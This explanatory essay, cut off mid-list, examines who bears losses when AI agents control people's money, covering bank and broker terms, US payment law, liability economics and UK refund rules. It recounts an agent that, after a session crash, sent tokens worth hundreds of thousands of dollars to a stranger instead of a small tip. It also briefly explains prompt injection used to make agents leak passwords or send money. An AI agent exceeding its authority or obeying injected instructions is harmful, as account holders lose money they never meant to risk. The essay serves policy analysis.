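# How to bound AI agents that hold authority over people's money

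## What it means to give an AI agent authority over money

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as placing an order, sending a payment or booking a flight, as well as answer questions. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. In 2026 brokers, card issuers and crypto exchanges began to let customers connect agents to their accounts, while large US banks began to shut agents out. Most of these agents' actions are small and routine. The hard problem is how to bound the occasional action that costs a customer a lot of money.

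In an early case, in February 2026, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The crypto news site ForkLog reported that the goal was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged on X. On 22 February a man asked for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and then sent him all 52 million tokens.

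Estimates of the loss vary. The agent's own post put it at about $250,000, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats that figure. SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000 at the moment of transfer. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, which is the closest thing to a market test of their price. Fees from the publicity then brought the wallet back to more than $300,000 by the end of the day, but an ordinary account holder could not count on such luck.

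Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the cause in a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool name longer than the 200-character limit had crashed the session, so he started a new one. The agent's files survived on disk, but its working memory no longer included the earlier conversation, which was the only place that mentioned the 52 million tokens already in the wallet. The agent reread its old logs and relearned its habit of tipping, but not the balance. After buying the $300 worth of tokens, it checked the wallet, found 52 million and took that to be the amount it had just bought.

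Pash did not approve the transfer, and the setup did not require him to. The agent had delegated authority, which is permission to act on an account without the customer approving each action. A standing order at a bank also runs without approval for each payment, but the customer sets the amount and the payee, whereas here the agent chose both.

The result was a tail loss, meaning a loss that is rare but large compared with what the customer has or meant to risk. Even by the agent's own lower figure, the transfer was about 800 times the intended tip and five times the $50,000 Pash had deposited. He stood to lose whatever the wallet held when the error occurred, not only his deposit.

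### How an agent reaches an account

The crudest way to give an agent authority over money is to give it the customer's password. The agent logs in through the bank's website and can do whatever the customer could do there, including sending money. FDX, the industry body that sets standards for sharing bank data in North America, says in its brief *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) that the bank may be unable to tell such a session from a human one. Most bot-detection systems cannot tell an authorised agent from an unauthorised one. The customer can stop the agent by changing the password, but the bank has to detect it first, and there may be no company in between to hold responsible. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that US banks have already caught agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions.

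A read-only data connection is much narrower. The customer consents at the bank, and the bank gives a company, such as a budgeting app, a token, which is a digital key the bank can later cancel. An agent working for that company can then see balances and transactions but cannot move money. Revoking the token cuts off new data, though the agent keeps what it has already collected. The same kind of connection can also carry permission to start payments, and FDX treats the step from reading to acting as the point where the stakes rise. The bank may not notice when an agent replaces the company's fixed script, because calls made under the company's credentials look identical from either one.

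Brokers have mostly chosen to run the connection themselves, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent use outside software. Anthropic launched it in 2024, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). The broker offers a set of actions, such as showing a balance or placing an order, and the agent can request only those. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of a customer's accounts at the firm but trade only in a separate one. The customer can disconnect the agent at any time, and the broker can refuse a request because it runs the connection. Robinhood still warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

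Interactive Brokers (2026) connects Claude to the client's ordinary account without giving the AI provider a password. It holds every trade instruction in a tab until the client approves it. The agent therefore drafts trades but, strictly speaking, has no delegated authority over them.

An agent with a virtual card shops on its own and fetches the card number at checkout. In Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent can see that card's number, spending history and settings, but nothing else in the customer's accounts. The customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit, and can delete the card.

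A crypto wallet can let an agent move money without an intermediary. Pash's agent could send tokens directly, and on a public blockchain no bank or broker can reverse a completed transfer. The owner's only sure protection is to take the money out before the agent sends it. Newer wallets reintroduce a company as an intermediary. Catenaa's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Coinbase's Agentic Wallets keep the secret keys that authorise transfers inside Coinbase's own systems. The owner can also cap what the agent spends in a session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Cloudflare has announced a similar design, in which the owner's wallet funds a second one for the agent and sets its maximum spend.

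Nearly all of these products are less than a year old. Public (2026) billed itself as the first brokerage to offer agents for a customer's portfolio, and Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) covers the rivals that followed through the spring and summer. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital had opened to AI assistants by early September.

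| 2026 | Firm | What it launched |
|---|---|---|
| February | Coinbase | Agentic Wallets, which let agents hold and send crypto |
| 31 March | Public | Agents inside the brokerage that monitor markets, move money and trade |
| 27 May | Robinhood | A trading account and a virtual card for customers' own agents |
| 1 June | Interactive Brokers | Claude connection, with client approval of every trade |
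| 11 June | Coinbase | Coinbase for Agents, for trading and payments from a customer's account |
| Late June | SoFi | Composer, which automates a strategy that the customer sets in advance |
| 29 September | Robinhood | Built-in agents for all of its roughly 29 million customers |

Adoption has been quick. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic accounts before the September launch. Finder puts the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded.

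### How the money is lost

Some losses begin with a misread instruction. In one of Robinhood's sample requests, the user asks the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls 2% or more in a day. Most people would take that to mean one purchase on each day the price falls that far. An agent that checks the price every minute could also take it to mean one purchase per check while the price stays down. If the price stayed down for a full US trading session of six and a half hours, the agent would make 390 purchases, totaling $39,000.

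Pash's account suggests that Lobstar Wilde was following the right plan but had the wrong number for the tokens it had just bought, so clearer instructions would not have helped. The case is often grouped with those in which an agent misreads a plain-language instruction, which is how Finder describes it. Robinhood lists "incomplete or outdated information" among the things its customers' agents may act on.

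Third parties can also manipulate an agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone places text where the agent will read it to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the customer's. The customer can also be the attacker. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider put up a deposit and pay the user if the agent breaks a promised rule. The scheme accounts for users who deliberately provoke a breach, for instance by prompt injection, to collect the money. Pash first suspected a prompt injection but ruled it out, and the man with the tetanus story, though perhaps dishonest, asked for only $320.

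An agent can also make bad decisions without breaking any rule. For example, an agent with permission to pick stocks might buy one whose price then halves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has warned that agents can act beyond their authority, but an agent can also lose most of an account while staying within it. These losses are the hardest to call mistakes, since people lose their own money the same way every day.

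A faulty program can repeat a wrong order until something stops it, whereas a person usually notices the mistake before sending the fiftieth. Robinhood's built-in agents can run what the company calls Loops, including strategies that trade overnight. An alert for each trade does little to stop a fault while the customer is asleep.

Finally, many agents can fail together. Roberts raises the possibility that agents could confer with one another and move into or out of an asset en masse. In a June letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Finder summarises, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee said that agents trained on similar data could arrive at the same trade independently. This seems more likely, because it needs no communication. In the demonstration Roberts saw, a Robinhood customer could pick from three models. If one of them treats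 a false headline as true, thousands of accounts may sell in the same few minutes, and each customer would get a worse price because the others are selling too. This remains a forecast, because no such episode has yet shown up among retail agents.

### Why a good average is weak evidence

Suppose an agent is asked to send 10,000 tips of $300 and gets all but one right, and the one error costs $250,000. The agent is 99.99% accurate, and its average overpayment is $25 a tip. Someone judging the agent by its average, or by its typical result, would see very little wrong with it, even though the entire loss came from a single payment.

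Testing gives only limited assurance against rare, disastrous errors. If an agent has a chance p of such an error on each action, and the actions are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 tips without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If each disaster lost $250,000, that rate would mean an expected loss of $750 on every $300 tip. A thousand flawless trials therefore cannot show that the agent is worth using, even on average. Tests probably give even less assurance than this calculation suggests, because they tend to repeat ordinary conditions, and Pash's agent failed just after a crash.

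Scale also puts customers at risk. Roberts reports that by late September, agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. That count probably includes requests for data, because dividing Finder's total by it leaves very little money per transaction. If a tenth of the transactions were orders, and one order in a million went badly wrong, about three customers a day would suffer a serious loss while the platform's averages looked excellent.

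What does bound the largest loss, for a single customer, is the amount of money the agent can reach.

### Why insurance does not help

In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) does not cover the loss when an agent buys the wrong stock at a solvent broker, though many customers assume that some existing scheme would reimburse them. SIPC pays when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing, up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. As Finder explains, it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a claim over bad advice. When an agent buys the wrong stock, no assets are missing, because the customer owns what the agent bought.

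Deposit insurance has the same limit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers deposits, normally up to $250,000, if the bank fails, but it does not cover a payment that an agent sends to the wrong person. Crypto has even less protection. Robinhood tells customers that neither scheme covers the crypto they hold through it, and a wallet like Pash's involves no institution whose failure could be insured against.

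So someone has to absorb the loss or prevent it, and there are four main views about who and how. The first is that the customer chose the agent and should bear what it loses, and Robinhood's terms already leave the loss with the customer. The second is that the firm should repay the customer, since a firm can spread the cost and can make such losses rarer. The third is that hard limits should be set before the agent acts, in a system it cannot change. Robinhood does this in part with its separate trading account, and Coinbase does it with spending caps. The fourth and most restrictive view is that no outside agent, meaning one supplied by someone other than the bank or broker that holds the account, should move money at all. Large US banks have come close to this with the restrictions described in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

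## The view that the customer chooses and bears the loss

Most financial firms that deal with outside agents already have contracts saying that the customer chooses the agent and bears the loss. Few of them argue for this at length, but there is a serious case for it, drawn mostly from ordinary investing. A Robinhood customer can put all their savings into one stock, and if the stock collapses, nobody pays them back. If the customer instead chooses a program that buys the same stock, it is hard to see why they should be treated any better.

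The customer also controls more than the firm does. The customer picks the agent, writes its instructions, and decides how much money to give it and whether to approve each trade. Robinhood tells customers in its help page *Trading with your agent* that "all investment decisions are yours". The broker did not build the agent and may know nothing about it. Robinhood (2026) disclosed at its May launch that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents customers connect. If it had to cover the agents' mistakes, it would be insuring software it had never examined.

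Repayment would also invite abuse. Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to make a bet with even odds of doubling the money or losing it all. If the bet wins, the customer keeps the $10,000 gain. If it loses, the customer says the agent misunderstood and claims the $10,000 back. On average, the customer makes $5,000 at the broker's expense. Either the broker recovers the money through higher fees, which more careful customers also pay, or it refuses to deal with agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for their payments.

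On this view, the state should punish deception and otherwise leave people to take risks with their own money. Fraud law still applies to what a firm says about its product, and the SEC has used its powers against robo-advisers that misled clients.

### The terms customers accept

Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place, and the company is "not responsible for losses resulting from agent-generated decisions". Customers must also review their accounts and make sure the agent is working as intended. This is a lot to ask, since Robinhood itself warns that agents can be hard to monitor.

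Wells Fargo changed its online agreement on 24 November 2026. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement goes further, judging by the clauses from the new Section 15 that Faisal (2026) quotes in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. The bank treats whatever an agent submits as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". It does not screen agents' transactions, even for prompt injection. A customer who stops trusting an agent has to revoke its access, notify the bank and keep evidence of the revocation.

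Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The change only extends this rule from people, such as a spouse or a bookkeeper, to software.

Citi revised its terms in the same month. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes the change as a warning against using outside agents on the bank's website and app. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that the terms also treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act and leave the customer with the loss if someone hacks the agent. Citi had said in October that it did not allow outside agents to log in, so the new clause mainly affects customers who connect one anyway.

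According to 송, PNC and Citizens have followed JPMorgan and Bank of America. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of these banks are building their own AI assistants. That gives them a commercial reason to discourage outside agents, whatever they think of the risk.

### How Regulation E divides the loss

A bank's contract is not the only thing that decides who pays. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, limit what consumers lose to unauthorised payments from their bank accounts. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the trade group for US retail banks, sets out the limits:

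- A customer who reports an unauthorised payment within two days of discovering it loses at most $50.
- A customer who misses that deadline but reports within 60 days loses at most $500.
- After 60 days there is no cap.

The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and if it can't, the customer is not liable for it. US law therefore already puts nearly all of a tail loss from theft on the bank. If a thief takes $100,000 and the customer reports it promptly, the bank bears at least $99,950.

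Under an important exception to the rule, the caps may not apply if a customer gives an access device to another person and that person goes beyond the authority they were given. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching an account, and Wells Fargo's agreement expressly includes a username and password. If you lend a friend your bank card and PIN to withdraw $50 and the friend withdraws $500, the loss is yours because you trusted the friend and the bank had no say in it.

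The exception stops applying once the customer tells the bank that the other person's transfers are no longer authorised. It also does not apply if the other person obtained the device through fraud or robbery.

Suppose a customer has $12,000 in a bank account and gives an agent the password so it can pay household bills of up to $500. On Monday the agent sends $9,000 to the wrong company, which does not return it. On Tuesday the customer tells the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. On Wednesday the agent, which still has the password, sends the remaining $3,000. The table compares this case with an ordinary theft, on the assumption that the exception covers AI agents, which is disputed.

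| What happens | Customer loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and takes $9,000; the customer reports it the next day | up to $50 | at least $8,950 |
| The same theft, reported three weeks after the customer discovers it | up to $500 | at least $8,500 |
| Monday: the agent sends $9,000, far above its $500 limit | $9,000 | nothing |
| Wednesday: the agent sends $3,000 after the customer's notice; the customer reports it promptly | up to $50 | at least $2,950 |

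The $500 limit existed only in the customer's instructions, so it did not affect who paid. Reporting the error on Tuesday did not recover Monday's money, because notice only affects later payments. So notice is a decent remedy for small daily losses but a very poor one for a single large mistake. Even Wednesday's result is uncertain, because Wells Fargo's agreement for human representatives gives the bank a "reasonable opportunity to act" on a notice before it takes effect.

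### Credit cards, wires and trades

Credit cards are safer for the customer. Under a separate rule, Regulation Z, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use before notifying the issuer, and this cap does not rise to $500 or beyond. The issuer has to prove authorisation. The card networks voluntarily charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions and fund this through merchant fees.

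However, the $50 cap does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is authority that an outsider would reasonably infer from the customer's behavior. The law firm Goodwin writes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best.

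The main difference between credit cards and bank transfers is that a cardholder can dispute an authorised purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer might argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. If such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, not the bank. Goodwin also expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim that it was not delivered as agreed, which is the kind of abuse that supporters of customer liability worry about.

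Wire transfers give the customer much less protection. They fall under state law, which is nearly identical in all 50 states. If the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if it was unauthorised. An agent that can pass the security check can therefore bind the customer to a very large payment. Business accounts are also less protected, because Regulation E covers only consumers. It is unclear whether Regulation E applies to crypto.

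Regulation E doesn't protect a Robinhood customer whose agent buys the wrong stock, because it covers payments rather than investment decisions. The customer has to rely on the contract and securities law. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, argue that Robinhood's disclosures leave important questions open. An agent that picks trades may be giving investment advice in the legal sense. If so, the developer, the platform or another firm that licenses the tool may owe the customer an adviser's duties, but it is unclear which.

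The same lawyers note that many fraud claims require proof that someone intended to deceive or manipulate, and when an agent acts on its own there may be no such person. Fraud law also does not cover most of the failures in question, because they are mistakes rather than lies. If a firm clearly warns customers that they could lose everything, it has not misled them about that risk, so they cannot use fraud law to recover the loss.

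### Whether software is a person with a device

The biggest legal uncertainty in this view is whether the access-device exception, which was written for people, covers software. The Consumer Bankers Association concedes that the exception's application to AI is "unclear, at best", even though its members would owe refunds if the exception did not apply. It adds that the standard legal definition of an agent assumes a human being, or people acting through a business, who can understand duties such as loyalty and care. Wells Fargo's May agreement likewise defined an authorised representative as "a person".

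Goodwin, however, calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled". In its view, customers who give their login to anyone else, "human or AI", must accept the results unless the bank failed to follow its own security procedures or they had already told it that the permission was withdrawn.

The banks have two decent replies to the objection that software is not a person. The first is that a company usually operates the agent. A customer who types a bank password into a service run by an AI company has arguably given it to that company, which is a legal person. This reply is weaker when the customer runs the agent on their own computer and no company holds the password.

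If the agent is not a person, it may just be a tool, like a web browser. Then the customer made the payment, and it was never unauthorised. A customer could therefore win the argument that software cannot be a person and still lose the case. The customer's best answer is probably that asking a tool to pay bills under $500 does not authorise a $9,000 payment. But customers also bear the loss from payments they mistype, so it is hard to predict what a court would do.

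Prompt injection further complicates the question of who bears the loss. If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing the password and then logs in, the customer can argue that the attacker obtained the access device through fraud, so the normal caps on liability should apply. If the attacker instead tricks the agent into sending the money, that argument is weaker because the password never changes hands, even though the customer's conduct and loss are the same in both cases.

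No court appears to have resolved these questions yet. Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Goodwin may prove right about the result, but "largely settled" seems too strong while the banks' own trade group is unsure.

### Whether a contract can waive the right

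The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive the rights it gives them. So if an agent's payment counts as unauthorised under the Act, a bank cannot avoid the $50 cap merely by putting "at your own risk" in its terms.

The banks can reply that their terms don't ask customers to waive any rights. Wells Fargo's May terms made customers solely responsible for their representatives' transactions "unless prohibited by applicable law", and Faisal quotes a similar qualification, "subject to applicable law or regulation", from the new section on agents. On the banks' reading, federal law already treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the agent access, and the contract only makes this explicit.

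The dispute is then about what "authorised" means. A clause that deems every agent payment authorised would leave the right to a refund formally in place, but it would decide in advance the one fact that the right depends on, which the bank would otherwise have to prove. If courts accepted such clauses in full, banks could use them to avoid most of the burden of proof. A court could reasonably refuse to do so for that reason, at least where the payment plainly broke the customer's instructions. The requirement that customers keep evidence of revocation raises a similar problem, because the law puts the burden of proof on the bank.

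Few customers are likely to get a ruling. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives the right to bring a class action, so a customer who believes the clause is invalid usually has to challenge it alone, over their own loss. Many will presumably read "deemed authorised", assume they have no claim and never ask for their money back. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, describes the banks as telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked, but the terms cannot have that effect if federal law provides otherwise.

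### Whether a customer can judge the risk

The argument from choice is strongest when customers know roughly what they are choosing. Robinhood says it does not audit agents, but its customers are in a worse position to do so. A customer who has watched an agent make 100 trades without a serious error can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. If Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agentic accounts each made 100 trades and the company found no serious errors in those 20 million trades, it could put the average rate below about 1 in 7 million. Robinhood would have to separate errors from bets that went badly, and the rate would vary between agents, but it could still learn far more than any customer.

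Robinhood also seems able to see more than its disclaimer suggests. In the same announcement, it says that it doesn't monitor or audit agents, and that if a trade or payment looks wrong, support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and what it did. These statements are consistent, since reviewing a complaint is different from supervising every agent, but the second weakens the claim that the broker knows too little to share responsibility. If staff can compare the instruction with the result, they can also catch some of the customers who falsely blame their agents for a losing trade.

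The firms' best reply is that customers need to know only the most they could lose and whether they can afford it, not how often an agent fails. A Robinhood customer who puts $1,000 in the separate agentic account can work that out without understanding language models. At launch the agent could trade only shares and could not sell short (bet on a price fall), so the customer could lose no more than the deposit. This is a good answer, and probably the strongest part of the view.

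How much a customer can lose depends on the account, though. Robinhood said in May that it would add options and futures, and it warns customers that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Once agents can trade these products, the deposit may no longer limit the loss. A bank customer who gives an agent a password has usually exposed everything the login can reach. Wells Fargo lets customers restrict some human users to viewing balances, but an agent that logs in as the customer gets the customer's full access. Such a customer can still choose not to use an agent, but has no easy way to use one with less risk.

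The argument that firms cannot audit what they did not build is also getting weaker. Customers who use Robinhood's built-in agents still choose a model, but they choose from the broker's own short list, and the broker can test every model on it. Wells Fargo's November terms hold customers responsible for what people do with the account access they give them, including through the bank's own AI tools. The bank can argue that the customer chose those people, but it cannot claim that someone else built the tools.

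Finally, a customer who hires a human agent bears the risk but is owed duties of loyalty, obedience and care, and can sue if the agent breaks them. A customer who uses an AI agent may be bound by what it does without having anyone to sue. Goodwin regards claims against the company that provides the agent as unresolved, to be decided case by case on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought customers might also have product liability claims, but doubted that many would pursue small ones, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online services' terms. The customer will therefore usually bear a loss of a few thousand dollars, even if someone else was at fault.

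## The view that the firm should repay the loss

The case for repayment is that whoever is best able to prevent a loss should pay for it. A broker that has to cover its agents' errors will adopt any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, such as testing models before offering them or pausing orders far larger than the customer's usual ones. Regulators don't have to work out which precautions those are. Customers can take few of these precautions themselves, and a firm that doesn't have to cover errors has little reason to take them beyond keeping its customers happy.

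Consumer groups have come close to taking this position on agents. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of the House Financial Services Committee that safe harbours for AI would "encourage risky conduct" and leave the victims, not the companies responsible, to bear the cost. It also asked them to keep consumers protected as agents spread, but that request did not extend to refunds for an agent's honest mistakes. Rust (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, calls US protection for scam victims "at best thin". The argument from incentives is more explicit in UK policy on payment fraud. One stated aim of the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) is to increase spending on prevention by "making every payment firm meet the cost of reimbursing".

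### Why a liable firm takes care

The theory comes from law and economics. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of controlling accidents. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, while regulation requires everyone to meet a standard of care beforehand.

In the model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The total expected cost to society is

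x + p(x)h

The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1, where p(x) is the probability of harm when the firm spends x on care and h is the size of the harm. A firm that always pays for the whole harm bears this total itself, so it chooses the right level of care without being told to.

Suppose a small company runs trading agents, and a certain fault would cost its customers $100,000. Without testing, the fault has a 50% chance of occurring in a given year. Each $5,000 of testing halves that chance.

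| Spent on testing | Chance of the fault | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 25% | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| $10,000 | 12.5% | $12,500 | $22,500 |
| $15,000 | 6.25% | $6,250 | $21,250 |
| $20,000 | 3.125% | $3,125 | $23,125 |

A company that has to repay its customers will spend $15,000, because the third $5,000 saves $6,250 in expected refunds, while a fourth $5,000 would save only $3,125.

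A regulator could do as well only if it knew these figures for every company. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Agents vary at least as much as these firms do. One that buys groceries with a $100 card needs a different amount of testing from one that trades options.

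### When liability fails

Firms do not always pay for the whole harm. If y is the firm's assets and q is the probability that the victims sue, the firm's own expected cost is

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

The last term means that the firm pays the harm or everything it has, whichever is smaller. This matters most for tail losses.

Suppose the same company has $2 million in assets, and a second fault would cost its customers $50 million. The chance of this fault is 0.1% a year, and each $5,000 of testing halves that chance. The expected loss is $50,000, the same as before, so the right amount of testing is still $15,000. But the company can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected bill is only $2,000. The first $5,000 of testing would reduce that bill by $1,000, so the company does no testing, even though that $5,000 would save its customers $25,000 on average.

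The company therefore takes the right amount of care to prevent the common fault and none to prevent the rare one. A $50 million loss is plausible even for a small company, because one bad model update could affect all its customers at once.

A low chance of being sued has a similar effect. If only one in ten of the $100,000 faults led to a claim, the company's expected bill would fall from $50,000 to $5,000. The first $5,000 of testing would then save it only $2,500, so it would not test for the common fault either. Shavell says victims might not sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, or because the harm is so widely spread that no one finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Both seem likely with agents. A customer who sold at a poor price may not know whether to blame the market, the model or a vague instruction, and might have lost only $40.

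Shavell also considers firms that underestimate a risk the regulator understands better. Liability leads these firms to take too little care, even when they can pay for the harm. This could easily happen with an agent error that has not occurred yet.

In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the answer changes with the parties' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

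| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better of the two alone | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the best policy combines a fairly low standard with liability, which makes the more dangerous parties do more than the minimum. In the third, liability is too weak to add anything. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists administrative cost as a further factor. It tends to favour liability, because a court acts only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to check compliance all the time.

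### Capital and insurance

Supporters of repayment can reply that if firms have too little to lose, the law should make them hold more assets. The model supports this, since liability alone produces the right level of care when a firm's assets cover the harm and a lawsuit is certain. But the company in the example would need at least $10 million at stake before it bought its first $5,000 of testing against the $50 million fault, and $40 million before it bought the full $15,000. Few start-ups could set aside $40 million, so such a rule would probably leave the business to large firms.

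Compulsory insurance is cheaper for the company. A fair premium for the untested $50 million fault would be $50,000 a year. If the insurer could verify $15,000 of testing and cut the premium to $6,250, the company would save $28,750 a year after paying for the testing, which would restore its incentive to test. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, testing would save the company nothing.

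Insurance only works if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. That is hard for products that are less than a year old and have almost no record of large losses. Insurers also prefer independent risks, and companies that build on the same model may all have to claim at once. The provider's deposit that Hua and colleagues propose solves the problem of an empty bank account only up to the size of the deposit.

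### How the UK makes payment firms repay

The UK has had a compulsory repayment scheme since 7 October 2024. It covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer themselves. The main rules come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025):

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, charities and very small businesses |
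| Payments covered | Transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments or CHAPS, the two main transfer systems |
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Who pays | The victim's bank pays the refund, then recovers half from the bank that received the money |
| Excess | Up to £100, if the victim's bank chooses to deduct it |
| Deadline for the bank | Five business days, or up to 35 if it has to wait for information |
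| Deadline for the victim | 13 months after the last payment |
| Exceptions | Fraud or gross negligence by the customer |

A victim who loses £10,000 would typically get £9,900 back, with each bank paying £4,950. The receiving bank pays half because it provides the fraudster's account and may be the only firm able to spot it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that fraud losses fell in the scheme's first year and says the new incentive was clearest for receiving firms.

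The exceptions are narrow. Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness", such as ignoring a specific warning from the bank, and the bank has to prove it. Banks may not use their contracts to shift this burden of proof to the customer, though Wells Fargo's clause on agent payments comes close to doing so. Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. If an ombudsman or court overturns a bank's refusal to pay, that bank normally pays the whole refund and can't recover half of it.

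According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), firms had warned that large refunds could make some of them insolvent, especially small ones. The regulator first capped refunds at £415,000, then cut the cap to £85,000 just before the scheme began, although 120 of the 147 responses to its consultation favoured the higher figure. It expected the lower cap to cover 99.8% of cases in full but only about 90% of the money. The uncovered money would all come from the 0.2% of cases with the largest losses.

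Someone who loses £200,000 is left at least £115,000 short under the scheme. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud reimbursement protections* explains that they can still take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award up to £430,000. But the ombudsman decides each case on its merits.

The scheme does not cover most errors by agents, because it applies only when someone deceives the customer. If an agent misreads a bill and pays the wrong company, no fraud has occurred. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the attacker deceives the agent and the customer may know nothing about it. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) argues that the UK scheme, Regulation E in the United States and PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, all assume that a human makes the decision.

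The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's main financial regulator, has said it will consider whether agents' payments need new rules (Payment Expert, March 2026). But the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* lists changes to the fraud scheme for consultation in December 2026, and none are for agents.

### Chargebacks and the American Express promise

When a cardholder wins the kind of dispute described earlier, the merchant usually pays through a chargeback. The card issuer refunds the customer and takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that customers will request chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or orders the wrong bag.

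Chargebacks make sense when the merchant is at fault, but they are a poor remedy for an agent's mistake. A hotel that provides exactly the room the agent booked did nothing wrong and could not have known that the customer wanted a different city. If it has to pay anyway, it can do little to protect itself except ask the customer to confirm or turn agents away. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports the view of Chargebacks911, a company that handles card disputes, that the systems for resolving disputes over agents' purchases are largely missing. The problem is real, though the company has an obvious interest in pointing it out.

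American Express has offered to bear the cost itself. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that the company would protect cardholders against erroneous purchases by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which describe the protection as coming "in the future", set several conditions:

- The card is a US credit card, and the agent is registered with American Express.
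- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer approved, and the purchase departs from it.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.
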